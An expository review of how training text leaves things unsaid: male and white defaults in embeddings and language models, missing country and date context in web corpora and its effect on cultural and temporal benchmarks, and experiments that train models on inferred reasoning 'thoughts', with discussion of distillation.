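One objection is that "person" may resemble "man" simply because the two are sometimes synonyms, since "man" and "he" have long meant "human being" as well as "male". Bailey and colleagues therefore removed "he", "him", "his", "man" and related forms from the list, along with the matching words for women, and the effect for people words barely changed ($d$ = 0.43, and 0.76 in the replication). They kept "men" and "guys" on the list, though speakers also use both for mixed groups. Removing any single word also made little difference.

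*Intersectional Male-Centric and White-Centric Biases in Collective Concepts* (2024) used about 4,000 first names in place of words like "man", which can also mean any human being. The male-centred bias still appeared for Asian, Hispanic and white names, although it was weaker for Asian ones.

Changing the word list doesn't change the corpus, however. A sentence such as "if a person is late, he should call" puts "he" near "person", and "he" also appears near "guy" and "John". This shared context makes the vector for "person" more similar to those for "guy" and "John", even if "he" isn't on any list. So these checks rule out a confusion in the test words, but the generic "he" may still account for part of the bias in the text. Separating its effect from the rest of the bias would require embeddings trained on a corpus with every generic "he" replaced.

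Men's words might also lie closer to "person" because the web contains more text about men. Bailey and colleagues found no significant difference in how the words on their two lists ranked by frequency. That comparison gives "laddie" as much weight as "he", so it doesn't show that the web contains as much text about women as about men. Their better argument is that extra text about men would make the vectors for men's words more precise, but that precision alone is no reason for the vectors to lie closer to "person".

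### Racial labels in the news

Embeddings reflect which words appear near a word, but not how often writers chose to add a label. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez counted labels in News on the Web, a collection of 20 billion words from English-language online newspapers and magazines. The figures below are the number of times each label came directly before a noun, per 10,000 uses of that noun.

| Label | person | woman | man |
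|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 38 | 160 | 130 |
| White | 19 | 48 | 53 |
| Asian | 1.7 | 13 | 4.6 |
| Hispanic | 0.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Native American | 0.1 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Native Hawaiian | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

They compared these rates with each group's share of the US population in the 2020 census, treating each pairing of a label and a noun as one data point. The Spearman correlation, which measures only how well two rankings agree, was 0.67. The Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, was 0.21 and not statistically significant. Larger groups tend to get more labels, but not in proportion to their size.

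"Black" is the main exception. The United States has roughly five white residents for every Black one, yet news writers call men "Black" about two and a half times as often as "white". Relative to population, racial labels are therefore about 12 times as frequent for Black men as for white men, and about 17 times as frequent for Black women as for white women. These figures are rough because the corpus includes news from other countries and newspapers don't write about everyone equally. Most people still get no label, and even "Black woman", the most frequent combination, accounts for only 1.6% of the uses of "woman".

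The counts can't show that writers label Black people *because* they regard whiteness as the norm. A writer covering maternal deaths among Black women has to use the phrase "Black women". In the earlier split of the reporting rate into $t$ and $d$, such articles raise $t$, the chance that the topic comes up. Markedness is a claim about $d$, the chance that a writer adds the label when the story is about something else, and a single count doesn't separate $d$ from $t$.

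### Adding a label to the same sentence

The main part of MARB (Marked Attribute and Reporting Bias) deals with this problem by changing only the label and keeping the rest of the sentence fixed. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez took 28,500 sentences from a web corpus, 9,500 for each of the phrases "a person", "a woman" and "a man". They made copies with a label inserted, so that "I was talking to a woman" became "I was talking to a trans woman". Then they measured how well language models predicted each version.

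Their measure was perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \ln p(w_t \mid w_{<t})\Big).$$

A model that gives every word in a sentence a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words each time. Adding a label with a probability of 1 in 1,000 raises the perplexity to about 12.5 in a 20-word sentence and to 25 in a four-word one. They left out the shortest sentences for this reason, though length still has some effect.

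They tested racial labels on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, three older models that learn to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. Ordinary perplexity doesn't apply to such models, so they used pseudo-perplexity, which hides each word in turn and combines the probabilities as perplexity does. They tested labels for sexuality and gender identity on Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, which predict the next word. To compare models with different vocabularies, they ranked the changes in perplexity and computed an effect size that would be 1 if a label made every sentence harder to predict.

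Every label raised perplexity on average in all six models, but almost any optional adjective would, since it is harder to predict than the average word. The differences between labels are more informative. In the race test, "black" and "white" raised perplexity less than the other labels did, which Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez connect with the American habit of discussing race in terms of black and white. "Allosexual", a term for people who are not asexual, was less expected than "asexual", as markedness would predict. "Cisgender" and "transgender" raised perplexity about equally, perhaps because public debate uses them as a pair.

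Models assigned a higher probability to the label "white" than to "Asian" or "Hispanic". This is compatible with markedness, even though white is the supposed default, because there are far more white people to describe. A default group can have the lowest rate of labelling per person and still collect more labels in total. The perplexity test measures the total, so it would have to be combined with population figures to give a rate per person.

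All six models penalised labels less in sentences about women than in sentences about men. The gap was especially large for "Asian" in the first test and for "bisexual", "cisgender" and "transgender" in Mistral. In the news counts, "Asian" is also almost three times as common before "woman" as before "man". Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez suggest that being a woman is already a marked attribute, and that one marked attribute makes another more likely. They also point to the way media sexualise Asian women and trans women.

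This result is less well controlled than the rest. Each labelled sentence has an unlabelled version, but the sentences about women differ from the sentences about men in more than gender. If web pages that mention "a woman" are more often about identity or discrimination than pages that mention "a man", labels would fit them better for that reason alone. Swapping "woman" for "man" within each sentence would remove the problem.

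### Descriptions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

While perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text, Cheng and colleagues studied the text that models generate. They asked GPT-3.5 in late 2022 and GPT-4 in May 2023 for 2,700 short self-descriptions, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The prompts covered every combination of five racial or ethnic groups and three genders.

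To find the words that set one group apart, they used a method that Monroe and colleagues published in 2008. It compares the odds of a word $w$ in two sets of texts, $A$ and $B$:

$$\delta_w = \ln\frac{y_w^A + a_w}{n^A + a_0 - y_w^A - a_w} - \ln\frac{y_w^B + a_w}{n^B + a_0 - y_w^B - a_w}.$$

$y_w$ is the number of times the word occurs in a set, and $n$ is the total number of words in that set. The term $a_w$ adds occurrences according to how common the word is in the rest of the collection, and $a_0$ is the sum of these additions over all words. Without them, a word that appeared twice in one set and never in the other would seem to differ hugely between the sets. Dividing $\delta_w$ by its estimated standard error gives a $z$-score, and Cheng and colleagues kept words that scored above 1.96. For a combined group such as Asian women, a word had to pass this threshold in separate comparisons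 with the portraits of white people and those of men.

The words that distinguished descriptions of white people were mostly about colouring ("blue", "fair", "blonde", "freckles"). Those for other groups included "culture", "heritage", "proud" and "traditional". "Resilience" was used mainly for Black women, and the words for nonbinary people were largely about gender ("identity", "norms", "pronouns"). In GPT-4's descriptions, a white man mentions that his skin reddens in the sun, while an Asian woman says her eyes hold "the stories and secrets of my ancestry". The same tendency appeared in stories, where the only words that distinguished the unmarked groups, apart from explicit labels, were neutral ones like "town" and "shop", whereas stories about Asian characters featured martial arts.

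Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' portraits with descriptions by white and Black Americans, who had answered the same prompts either as themselves or imagining that they belonged to the other group. The models' portraits contained more words from published lists of stereotypes than the human descriptions did, though only flattering or neutral words such as "tall" and "athletic". The lists were a crude measure, since GPT-3.5's portraits of white people contained more words from the list of Black stereotypes than its portraits of Black people did. This is part of the reason for comparing all words instead.

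Some of the marking may come from efforts to remove bias. In GPT-3.5's portraits, "independent" stood out only for women, and "leader" and "powerful" only for Black people. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the developers' corrections produced these words. If so, the corrections created a new asymmetry, because praising only some groups for being independent implies that their independence is worth remarking on. OpenAI had not published enough about its methods for anyone to check.

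*Marked Personas* doesn't show whom a model imagines when a prompt names no group. Every prompt in the study named one, including "white" and "man", and the researchers decided in advance which groups counted as unmarked. *Language models generate widespread intersectional biases* makes a related criticism of this type of test, that people can encounter bias without typing an identity into the prompt. A direct test of defaults would ask for a description of "a person" and record whom the model describes.

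The models in these studies are also old. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2022 and 2023, and the newest models MARB tested date from 2024. MARB also tested its models without any further training, so its results don't carry over to current assistants, whose later training may have weakened or reversed such defaults.

### Masculine predictions in fiction

In a more recent study, *Crossing the Gender Binary*, Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert (2026) took sentences with an unspecified "person" or "people" from 336 works in a science fiction series and from 700 general novels, mostly from the twentieth century. They hid the word and collected the five replacements that RoBERTa, also an old model (2019), rated most likely. Another model, Gemini, then sorted the replacements by gender.

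When Liu and colleagues hid "person" or "people" in fiction, most of the predicted words were neutral, but masculine words were about twice as common as feminine ones. In general fiction, 52.4% of the predictions were neutral, 14.9% masculine and 7.5% feminine. In science fiction, the figures were 57.4%, 11.4% and 5.1%. When they hid "woman" or "women", about 17% of the predictions were masculine. When they hid "man" or "men", 8.2% were feminine in general fiction and 9.5% in science fiction.

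Some of the masculine predictions for "person" may be the generic "man". Liu and colleagues removed sentences with the generic sense when "man" was the hidden word, but they didn't check the sense of "man" when RoBERTa predicted it. Other masculine predictions may be correct. If a novel calls a male engineer "a practical person", then "man" fits him, and a collection of novels with more male engineers will produce more such cases. Neither explanation works for a sentence in Pat Cadigan's *Synners* about the inventor of brain sockets, whom the novel identifies as a woman. RoBERTa's top prediction was "man", and none of its top five was feminine. Using the rest of each book to record the character's gender for every sentence in the sample would show how many of the masculine predictions are errors.

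### Designs that separate the explanations

A test in *Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Dawkins, 2021) comes close to ruling out both the generic "man" and the influence of topic. The system tested judges whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. "A person prepared a meal" doesn't specify whether the cook was a man or a woman, so the right answer is always that the question is open. But the system gave a probability of 0.929 that the sentence entails "He prepared a meal", and 0.238 that it entails "She prepared a meal".

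The two conclusions differ only in the pronoun, so the topic can't explain the gap. The generic "he" might explain it, but Dawkins built 15,744 such pairs that also used "gentleman" and "lady", "guy" and "girl", and "man" and "woman". The gap remained for the nouns, and it also appeared in a further test with first names. "Gentleman" has no generic sense, so it is a mistake to conclude from "a person" that a gentleman did the cooking.

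Dawkins also tried embeddings that other researchers had altered to remove gender bias. Some closed the gap between "he" and "she", but none closed it for the nouns. Closing the gap isn't enough, because a system can treat both genders alike by wrongly inferring that a person must be a man and also that the person must be a woman. The system was small and built for this one task, so we can infer little about larger models from the size of the effect, but the same sentence pairs would work as test questions for any of them.

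These pairs can show that a model treats "person" as male, but not where it learned to do so, since a corpus full of generic "he" and a corpus whose writers mostly had men in mind could both teach it. The best evidence of what writers assume would come from photo captions, because the picture fixes both the topic and the person, so the only thing that varies is whether the writer mentions gender or race.

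## The place, culture and date a text assumes

A web page rarely comes with a record of where and when its author was writing, even though its meaning may depend on both. Linguists use the term deixis for words like "here", "yesterday" and "this year", which refer to something only in relation to the speaker, the place and the moment. On a page from 2016, "this year" means 2016. "The president" isn't strictly deictic, but readers still need a country and a date to know who it is. "A normal breakfast" means toast in one town and rice in another.

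Local readers supply the missing context without noticing, as passers-by do when they read "Back at 2" on a shop door. People who build training corpora usually remove more context by reducing each page to plain text, dropping its web address, and mixing it with pages from other countries and years.

### From many local answers to one default

*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) gives the example of a language model that answers "September" when asked when the school year starts. That is roughly right for the United States and wrong for Australia, India and Japan. The model has probably learned the right months for those countries too, but nothing in the question indicates which country the user means.

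In symbols, a model that fits its corpus perfectly gives an answer $a$ to a question $q$ with probability

$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_c p(c \mid q)\; p(a \mid q, c),$$

where $c$ is a context, such as a country and a year, and $p(c \mid q)$ is the share of such passages that come from that context.

Suppose the web holds 1,000 sentences about when the school year starts, each correct for its writer's country. Of these, 700 come from countries where it starts in September, 200 from countries where it starts in January, and 100 from countries where it starts in April. If nobody names the country, a model trained on them gives September a probability of 70%.

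But some writers do name the country. People writing for their neighbours tend to leave it out, while someone who describes Japanese schools in English often has foreign readers in mind and includes it. Suppose 10% of the September writers name their country and 50% of the others do. The sentences without a country then number 630, 100 and 50, and September's share rises to 81%. If the model always gives its most probable answer, users who don't name a country will get September every time. They won't get a month in between, such as June, because the model averages probabilities rather than dates.

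A longer question can reduce the problem by providing more evidence about $c$. For example, if a parent mentions that the summer holidays begin just before Christmas, $p(c \mid q)$ shifts towards the southern hemisphere.

### Everyday life in different countries

Local writers have little reason to mention what people eat for breakfast, because everyone around them already knows. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests how much of this everyday knowledge language models have. People from 16 countries and regions wrote questions about food, sports, family, education, holidays and work, such as which snack is common among preschool children. The team turned these into 500 templates and had them translated, which gave questions in 13 languages. Usually five local people each gave up to three answers to a question, and a model's answer counted as correct if it matched any of theirs.

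Across 16 models, the average score in the local language was 79% for the United States, 69% for Spain, 51% for Iran, 21% for northern Nigeria and 12% for Ethiopia. Part of this gap comes from language. Models did better in English than in the local language when the latter had little text online, and worse in English when it had a lot. But GPT-4 also scored 32 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea, and both sets of questions were in Korean. (The North Korean answers are less certain, because Myung and colleagues had few people to ask and some of them hadn't lived there for half their lives.)

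Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, extended the test to 33 pairs of a language and a culture and ran it as a public competition, with final submissions from 62 teams. They also tested GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt. These are some of its scores on the new short-answer questions, as percentages:

| Country or region | Local language | English |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 31.2 (Arabic) | 43.4 |
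| Sri Lanka | 38.6 (Tamil) | 47.4 |
| Ireland | 41.0 (Irish) | 60.0 |
| Basque Country | 46.0 (Basque) | 53.6 |
| Japan | 66.4 (Japanese) | 54.0 |
| France | 78.6 (French) | 67.4 |
| Singapore | 65.2 (Tamil), 76.6 (Malay), 80.8 (Mandarin) | 85.2 |

Scores in the English column range from 43% to 85%, even though the language is the same. In Tamil, the model scored 27 points higher on Singapore than on Sri Lanka. So language can't explain the whole gap, although the scores aren't strictly comparable between countries, because a question becomes easier when local people disagree and the organisers accept more answers. Strict matching also gives some models lower scores than they deserve. One team had people check its system's answers in Persian, and they rated the system 18 points higher than the automatic scorer did.

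The older questions are no longer a reliable test. Two teams got every question about China right, and some submissions scored almost as well on Ethiopia, where the average had been 12% two years earlier. The organisers suspect that newer models were trained on the questions, which have been public since 2024. For the new questions, the winning team looked up passages about each region and gave them to GPT-5.2, which averaged 59.5%, the same as GPT-4.1 without any help.

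Every question in these tests names the country, so a wrong answer can't be due to missing context. Either the model hasn't learned the fact, or it favors a more common answer from elsewhere. In the multiple-choice version, the wrong options are answers from other countries. GPT-4.1 averaged 93% on the new multiple-choice questions, and 85% on those about Morocco. It can therefore often pick out a local answer that it wouldn't produce without seeing the options, although it may sometimes do so by ruling out those that clearly belong to another country.

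### Western answers in Arabic sentences

In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) collected 628 Arabic sentences based on tweets, blanked out an item such as a dish, a drink or a person's name, and had models fill the gap. In 378 of the sentences, nothing pointed to a particular culture, so the model's choice showed its default. Models often filled the gap with something Western even though the other 250 sentences contained a reference to Arab culture. For example, one model suggested an alcoholic drink in a sentence that mentioned Islamic prayer.

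Models give Western answers even in Arabic, perhaps partly because a lot of Arabic text is about the West. When the team gathered place names from Wikidata, a free database linked to Wikipedia, the entries with Arabic labels included about 9,500 places in North America, 1,500 in Europe and only 1,000 in the Arab world. They also trained n-gram models, which predict a word from counts of short word sequences, on six Arabic corpora. These models learn only from the corpus, so any preference for Western items must come from it. The comparison suggested that Wikipedia, which many dataset builders treat as a standard for good text, may be a poor source for avoiding this preference. It doesn't show how much of the bias in a large multilingual model comes from its Arabic training text and how much from its English text.

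In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) asked OLMo-7B, whose training data are public, about food and clothing in 110 cultures and traced its answers to individual documents. The model gave more memorised answers for cultures that appear often in the corpus, and none for some rare ones. It also tended to name extremely common items whichever culture the prompt mentioned. Adding a user's country to the prompt can supply missing context, but it won't help much if the model has learned almost nothing about that country.

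### Old text in new corpora

Developers usually publish a cutoff date, the date up to which they collected text. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, found that a model's knowledge often isn't current up to that date. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured the perplexity of each month's versions. They called the month with the lowest perplexity, whose text the model predicts best, the effective cutoff.

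Models trained on The Pile had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that corpus. The RedPajama models were trained on a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but their effective cutoff was mid-2019. A search of the RedPajama corpus showed that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023.

Much of this old text came from recent crawls. Other websites copy Wikipedia articles and leave the copies unchanged for years. Suppose one site copies an article each year from 2019 to 2023 and keeps every copy online. A corpus that combines one crawl from each of those years will contain the 2019 copy five times, the 2020 copy four times and the 2023 copy once. A third of the copies will date from 2019 and only 7% from 2023.

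Removing duplicates should prevent this, but the copies often differ in spacing or citation numbers, so the software misses them. The RefinedWeb corpus excludes Wikipedia's own site, but a model trained only on that corpus still had an effective cutoff of about January 2020 because so many other sites had copied the articles.

The Pile avoided the problem because its builders deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times. Removing the repeats made the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia earlier and less distinct.

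These dates are approximate because the lowest point of the curve is often shallow. The problem also mostly affects pages that people keep revising. For *New York Times* articles, which change little after publication, the effective cutoffs matched the stated ones. *LLMLagBench* (2025) likewise finds a single boundary for Grok-4, in late 2024, where the model's answers get worse and it begins to refuse questions.

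Perplexity shows which version of an article a model fits best, but not which facts it will give when asked. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) tested those facts directly with 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. LLaMa2, whose training data ended in September 2022, did best when marked against the answers for 2019.

They then trained LLaMa2 further on question-and-answer pairs that mentioned no date but were correct for 2022. Its score on other questions, marked against the 2022 answers, rose by up to 62% in relative terms. To avoid just teaching it new facts, they picked training questions it could already sometimes answer correctly and drew the test questions from different Wikipedia pages. LLaMa2 therefore seems to have learned many of the newer answers before this training but given older ones by default.

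### Which year a model takes it to be

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's default year through grammar. They gave models the words "In 1960 there" and recorded whether the next word was in the past tense ("was") or in the present or future ("is", "will"). Repeating this for other years shows where the past tense stops being more likely. For 13 models that had only had pretraining, this turning point was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data. The method from *Dated Data* missed by 2.71 years. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose data end in December 2023, the tense test gives 2022 and the Wikipedia test gives May 2019.

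Both results can be right, because they measure different things. People rarely write about a year long before it arrives, so the past tense soon becomes the usual one for that year, even in a corpus of mostly older text. The Wikipedia test depends on how many copies of each version the corpus contains. So a model can continue "In 2021 there" with "was" and still name the office-holders of 2019.

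Researchers asked OLMo2-1B what year it was. After pretraining, its answers varied widely with the wording of the question and averaged 2011. After further training on example conversations, it always answered 2023, the most common year in those conversations. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the conversations, the model trained on them answered 2223.

Developers often put today's date in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this with 351 years. A version of OLMo2-1B trained to use such a prompt stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its choice of tense matched that year in only 1.7% of cases. Qwen3.5-27B, a larger and more recent model, stated the right year every time and matched the tense to it in 53.3% of cases. So a date in the prompt doesn't guarantee that everything the model writes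 will fit that date. Tense is a minor matter, and the study doesn't show whether factual answers are equally hard to change.

### Training with the source attached

To avoid separating a text from its context, dataset builders can put a label $m$, such as the web address, the country or the date, in front of each document. The model then learns $p(w \mid m)$, the probability of a text $w$ given its label, and a user can choose a context by supplying a label.

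In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's name in front of every document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7% for one trained on the same data without the names. Without the names, it took 50% more data to match the first model's average.

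The labels also gave users some control. Without help, the labelled model correctly answered 54.7% of a set of commonsense questions. It answered 60.9% correctly when the address of a trivia site came before the question, and 53.6% when the address was 4chan's, a forum known for offensive posts.

Replacing each website's name with a random string worked just as well. The labels apparently help by marking which documents belong together, even when the labels themselves are meaningless. The unlabelled final phase was essential, because without it the average on ordinary prompts fell to 50.3%. None of these tests measured whether the model still gave American answers to people in other countries, and Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, on English text.

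*MAPLE* tests whether models can answer the same question correctly for different countries. Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on English-language news, with or without the web address, country and continent in front of each article. They wrote 1,700 questions that don't name a country, such as which agency publishes the census, and paired each country with another that has a different answer. A model passes only if it scores the right answer higher for both countries.

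Both kinds of model received the country as a label with each question, so the comparison isolates the effect of labels in training. Training with labels raised the share of pairs passed from 6.0% to 7.8% for models with 1 billion parameters, and from 21.4% to 24.1% for those with 3 billion. These gains are small and may be partly due to chance, since the team trained each model only once.

Most of the benefit came from the web address, probably because it often reveals the country as well as the publication. But labels could not make up for missing text. When the team left a continent out of the training data, the models predicted news from there less well, even with labels.

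Training with labels may also make a model worse at working out the hidden context of a short text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports this effect in experiments on artificial languages with known rules. The result makes sense, because a model that always receives the context as a label has less need to learn to infer it. Users often ask short questions without any label, which is when a model most needs that skill.

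Dates are harder to attach than web addresses. A crawler records when it fetched a page, which can be years after somebody wrote it, as with the old Wikipedia copies. Labelling such a page with its crawl date would present old facts as new. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest publication dates as a next step, but they didn't test them.

### When a default is the right guess

A model given a question without context has to assume something, and the most common case is often a sensible choice. If 70% of the people who ask about the school year live in countries where it starts in September, then September is the right answer for more of them than any other month. Asking every user which country they mean would waste the time of those 70%. Attempts to correct a default can also make answers worse for the majority. In the SemEval competition, one team found that looking up documents improved answers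 about Ethiopia and Japan but sometimes made those about Britain and the United States worse.

This argument works only if the people asking resemble the people who wrote the corpus. A default that suits most users worldwide would be a poor one for a homework service in Australia. A model that assumes a particular country will be right about some of its users, but one that assumes the year is still 2019 will be wrong about all of them. Zhao and colleagues point out that most people want current answers, so an old default gives nearly everyone the wrong answer whenever the facts have changed since.

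A default is also an error when the prompt already supplies the context, as in the Arabic sentence about prayer. And even a reasonable guess can do harm if users don't know the model is guessing. Cheng, Marone and colleagues imagine someone who asks for tax advice, sees that the model has a 2023 cutoff and gets the rules for 2022. If the answer began with "Under the 2022 rules", the user would at least know to check whether those rules had changed.

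## Results without the reasoning, the failures or the doubts

Once they finish a text, writers discard most of the work behind it. A mathematician who tries five routes to a proof publishes the one that worked, and a chemist writes up the reaction that gave crystals. People who don't know the answer to a question usually don't reply to it. The text used to train language models therefore contains many conclusions but few of the false starts, checks and doubts that came before them.

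*Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) gives an example from algebra. A web page states a lemma about number systems contained in larger ones, and the whole proof is "This is immediate from the definitions." To follow it, a reader has to recall the definitions and notice that a polynomial with coefficients in the smaller system also has coefficients in the larger one. The page mentions neither step. Court opinions also leave out reasoning, since a judge weighs more precedents and consequences than the opinion discusses.

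### Inferring the missing reasoning

Missing steps make some words very hard to predict. For example, the largest whole number $n$ for which $n + 10$ divides $n^3 + 100$ is 890. The division leaves a remainder of $-900$, so $n + 10$ must divide 900 and can be at most 900. If a page gives only the question and "890", a model has to do all of this in a single prediction, and a small model can do little more than memorise the number. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with an answer of 890 reached by this kind of reasoning. If the page includes the steps, each follows fairly easily from the one before.

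Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat the unwritten background knowledge and reasoning as a hidden variable $Z$ behind each text $X$:

$$p(Z, X) = p(Z)\,p(X \mid Z).$$

A writer first has thoughts $Z$, then writes the text $X$ based on them. Ordinary pretraining fits only $p(X)$, the probability of the text summed over every train of thought that could have led to it. Ruan and colleagues train on thoughts and text together. Since nobody recorded the thoughts, they need a second distribution, $q(Z \mid X)$, to guess them from the finished text.

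The researchers cut each document into chunks of about eight sentences. For each chunk, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote a "thought" containing the background knowledge and reasoning that might lead from the preceding text to the chunk. They put this thought before or after its chunk at random, with equal probability. When the thought comes first, the model learns to write the thought $Z$ and then the text $X$, which is $p(Z, X)$. When the text comes first, the same model learns to infer the thought from it, which is $q(Z \mid X)$. Markers separate the thoughts from the human text, and the training is still ordinary next-word prediction.

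To test this, the researchers further trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on mathematical web pages. Every version had a budget of 8 billion training tokens, and all but one drew on the same 480 million tokens of human text. The scores are percentages of correct answers on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
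|---|---|---|
| Human text, repeated | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Human text, 8 billion different tokens | 11.2 | 13.3 |
| Paraphrases in several styles | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| Paraphrases with step-by-step reasoning | 19.4 | 21.1 |
| Human text with inferred thoughts | 25.4 | 33.6 |
| Inferred thoughts, not paired with their chunks | 22.4 | 20.2 |

The jump from 5.7% to 25.4% makes the method look better than it is, because the lower score comes from a model trained on the same pages up to 16 times. A fairer comparison is with the model trained on about 17 times as much human text without repetition. The model trained with inferred thoughts still scored more than twice as high on MATH.

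### The model that wrote the thoughts

GPT-4o-mini was far better at mathematics than TinyLlama, so TinyLlama may have learned some of GPT-4o-mini's own mathematics from its thoughts, whether or not they matched what the pages' writers had in mind. Researchers call it distillation when a weaker model improves by training on a stronger one's output.

The table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from distillation. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the step-by-step paraphrases and the thoughts, so the 6-point difference between them on MATH must come from something other than access to that model, such as keeping the thoughts separate from the text they explain. But the paraphrases scored 14 points more than repeated human text, and that gain could come from reasoning implicit in the pages, from GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge, or from both.

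Ruan and colleagues reduced the dependence on GPT-4o-mini by having the small model write its own thoughts. The procedure, which they call bootstrapping, runs as follows:

1. TinyLlama trains on 240 million tokens of human text with thoughts by GPT-4o-mini. This is the only outside help.
2. The trained model reads a separate corpus of 1.92 billion tokens and writes four candidate thoughts for each chunk.
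3. Each candidate gets a weight, $w = p(Z, X) / q(Z \mid X)$, which the same model computes.
4. The procedure picks one candidate at random, with chances in proportion to the weights.
5. A fresh copy of TinyLlama trains on the corpus with the chosen thoughts, and the new model goes back to step 2.

The weight is higher for a thought that is plausible in itself and makes the chunk easier to predict. Dividing by $q$ corrects for the model's tendency to propose some thoughts too often. As an invented example, suppose two thoughts explain a chunk equally well, each with $p(Z, X) = 0.004$, but the model proposes the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. Their weights are 0.005 and 0.02. If each appears once among the candidates, the second is picked four times out of five. With a large number of candidates, each would be picked half the time, as it should be. Four candidates correct the tendency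 only in part. Ruan and colleagues found that results improved steadily as they increased the number of candidates from one to eight.

Scores on MATH rose for three rounds, and for four when the researchers fine-tuned each model on practice problems before testing it. The bootstrapped models also beat models trained on the human text alone, with either the same amount of computation or the same number of passes over the corpus. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini only in the first step, so fresh distillation can't explain the improvement from one round to the next. It can explain the level the models started from, because TinyLlama first learned what a useful thought looks like from about 550 million tokens of GPT-4o-mini's writing, a lot of help for a small model.

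The one setback was on GSM8K, where scores fell over the rounds when the model had only a few worked examples in the prompt. The scores still stayed above those of the models trained on human text alone, and the drop disappeared after fine-tuning. Ruan and colleagues suspect that training on so much mathematical text had weakened the model's ability to process ordinary language, which word problems require.

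The procedure gives a thought a high weight if it helps the model predict the text, without checking whether the thought is true or whether the author ever had it. That may be enough to make the thought useful for training, but it doesn't show that the procedure has recovered what the author left out.

### Later experiments with inferred thoughts

Ishibashi and colleagues generated thoughts with a model much closer to the one they were training. They used Gemma2-9B-it, which Google had tuned to follow instructions, to generate thoughts for 150,000 scientific and technical texts and 150,000 legal ones, then trained the base model, Gemma2-9B, on the results. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the base model scored 65.8%. Training on the plain scientific texts raised this to 67.3%, and adding the thoughts raised it to 69.1%. For the legal texts, the scores were 66.7% without the thoughts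 and 68.1% with them.

These gains are much smaller than TinyLlama's, as one would expect if part of TinyLlama's gain came from a stronger teacher, but the models and tests also differ, so this is only weak evidence. The tuned model had still learned things that the base model hadn't. The test prompts also included example thoughts between the same tags the thought-trained models had seen before, which may have given those models an advantage.

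Wang and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, one on plain documents and the other on documents with thoughts written by Qwen3-8B. The thoughts raised the score on MATH from 9.1% to 21.8% and on GSM8K from 19.2% to 50.1%, even though the second model was trained on only about a third as many documents. An obvious worry is that the gains come from distillation, because Qwen3-8B had already had far more training than either model.

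Wang and colleagues always put the thought *after* the document, where it can't help the model predict the document, so it doesn't play the role of $Z$ in the formula. It is more like a reader's commentary than the thinking a writer does beforehand. The method works so well that explanations seem to be good training text whether or not they resemble anything the author thought.

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) moved from mathematics to general web text. They trained small models on 200 million tokens, with extra text generated by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and measured how well the models predicted real web pages they hadn't seen. They expressed each gain as how many times more human text a model would need to do as well without the generated text. With 32 generations per document, ordinary paraphrases gave a factor of 1.48, and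 inserting thoughts into the documents gave 1.80. Joining all the paraphrases of a page into one long document gave 1.64, so about half of the thoughts' advantage over ordinary paraphrases was available without adding any reasoning.

Kim and colleagues say they worry about distillation more for thoughts than for paraphrases. Distillation here means that the generated text only passes on a stronger model's abilities. Their best evidence against it is that a model five times larger gained more from the same text, when distillation should help less as the gap between the two models closes. But the gap had hardly closed, because even the larger model had only 200 million tokens of human text to learn from, while the stronger model, Llama 3.1 8B, had trained on about 15 trillion.

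A cruder check is to vary the size of the model that writes the thoughts. In one of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, thoughts from a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave better results than thoughts from one with 7 billion on six of eight tests. This isn't strong evidence against distillation, because both models had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, and even the smaller one could pass on DeepSeek-R1's habits.

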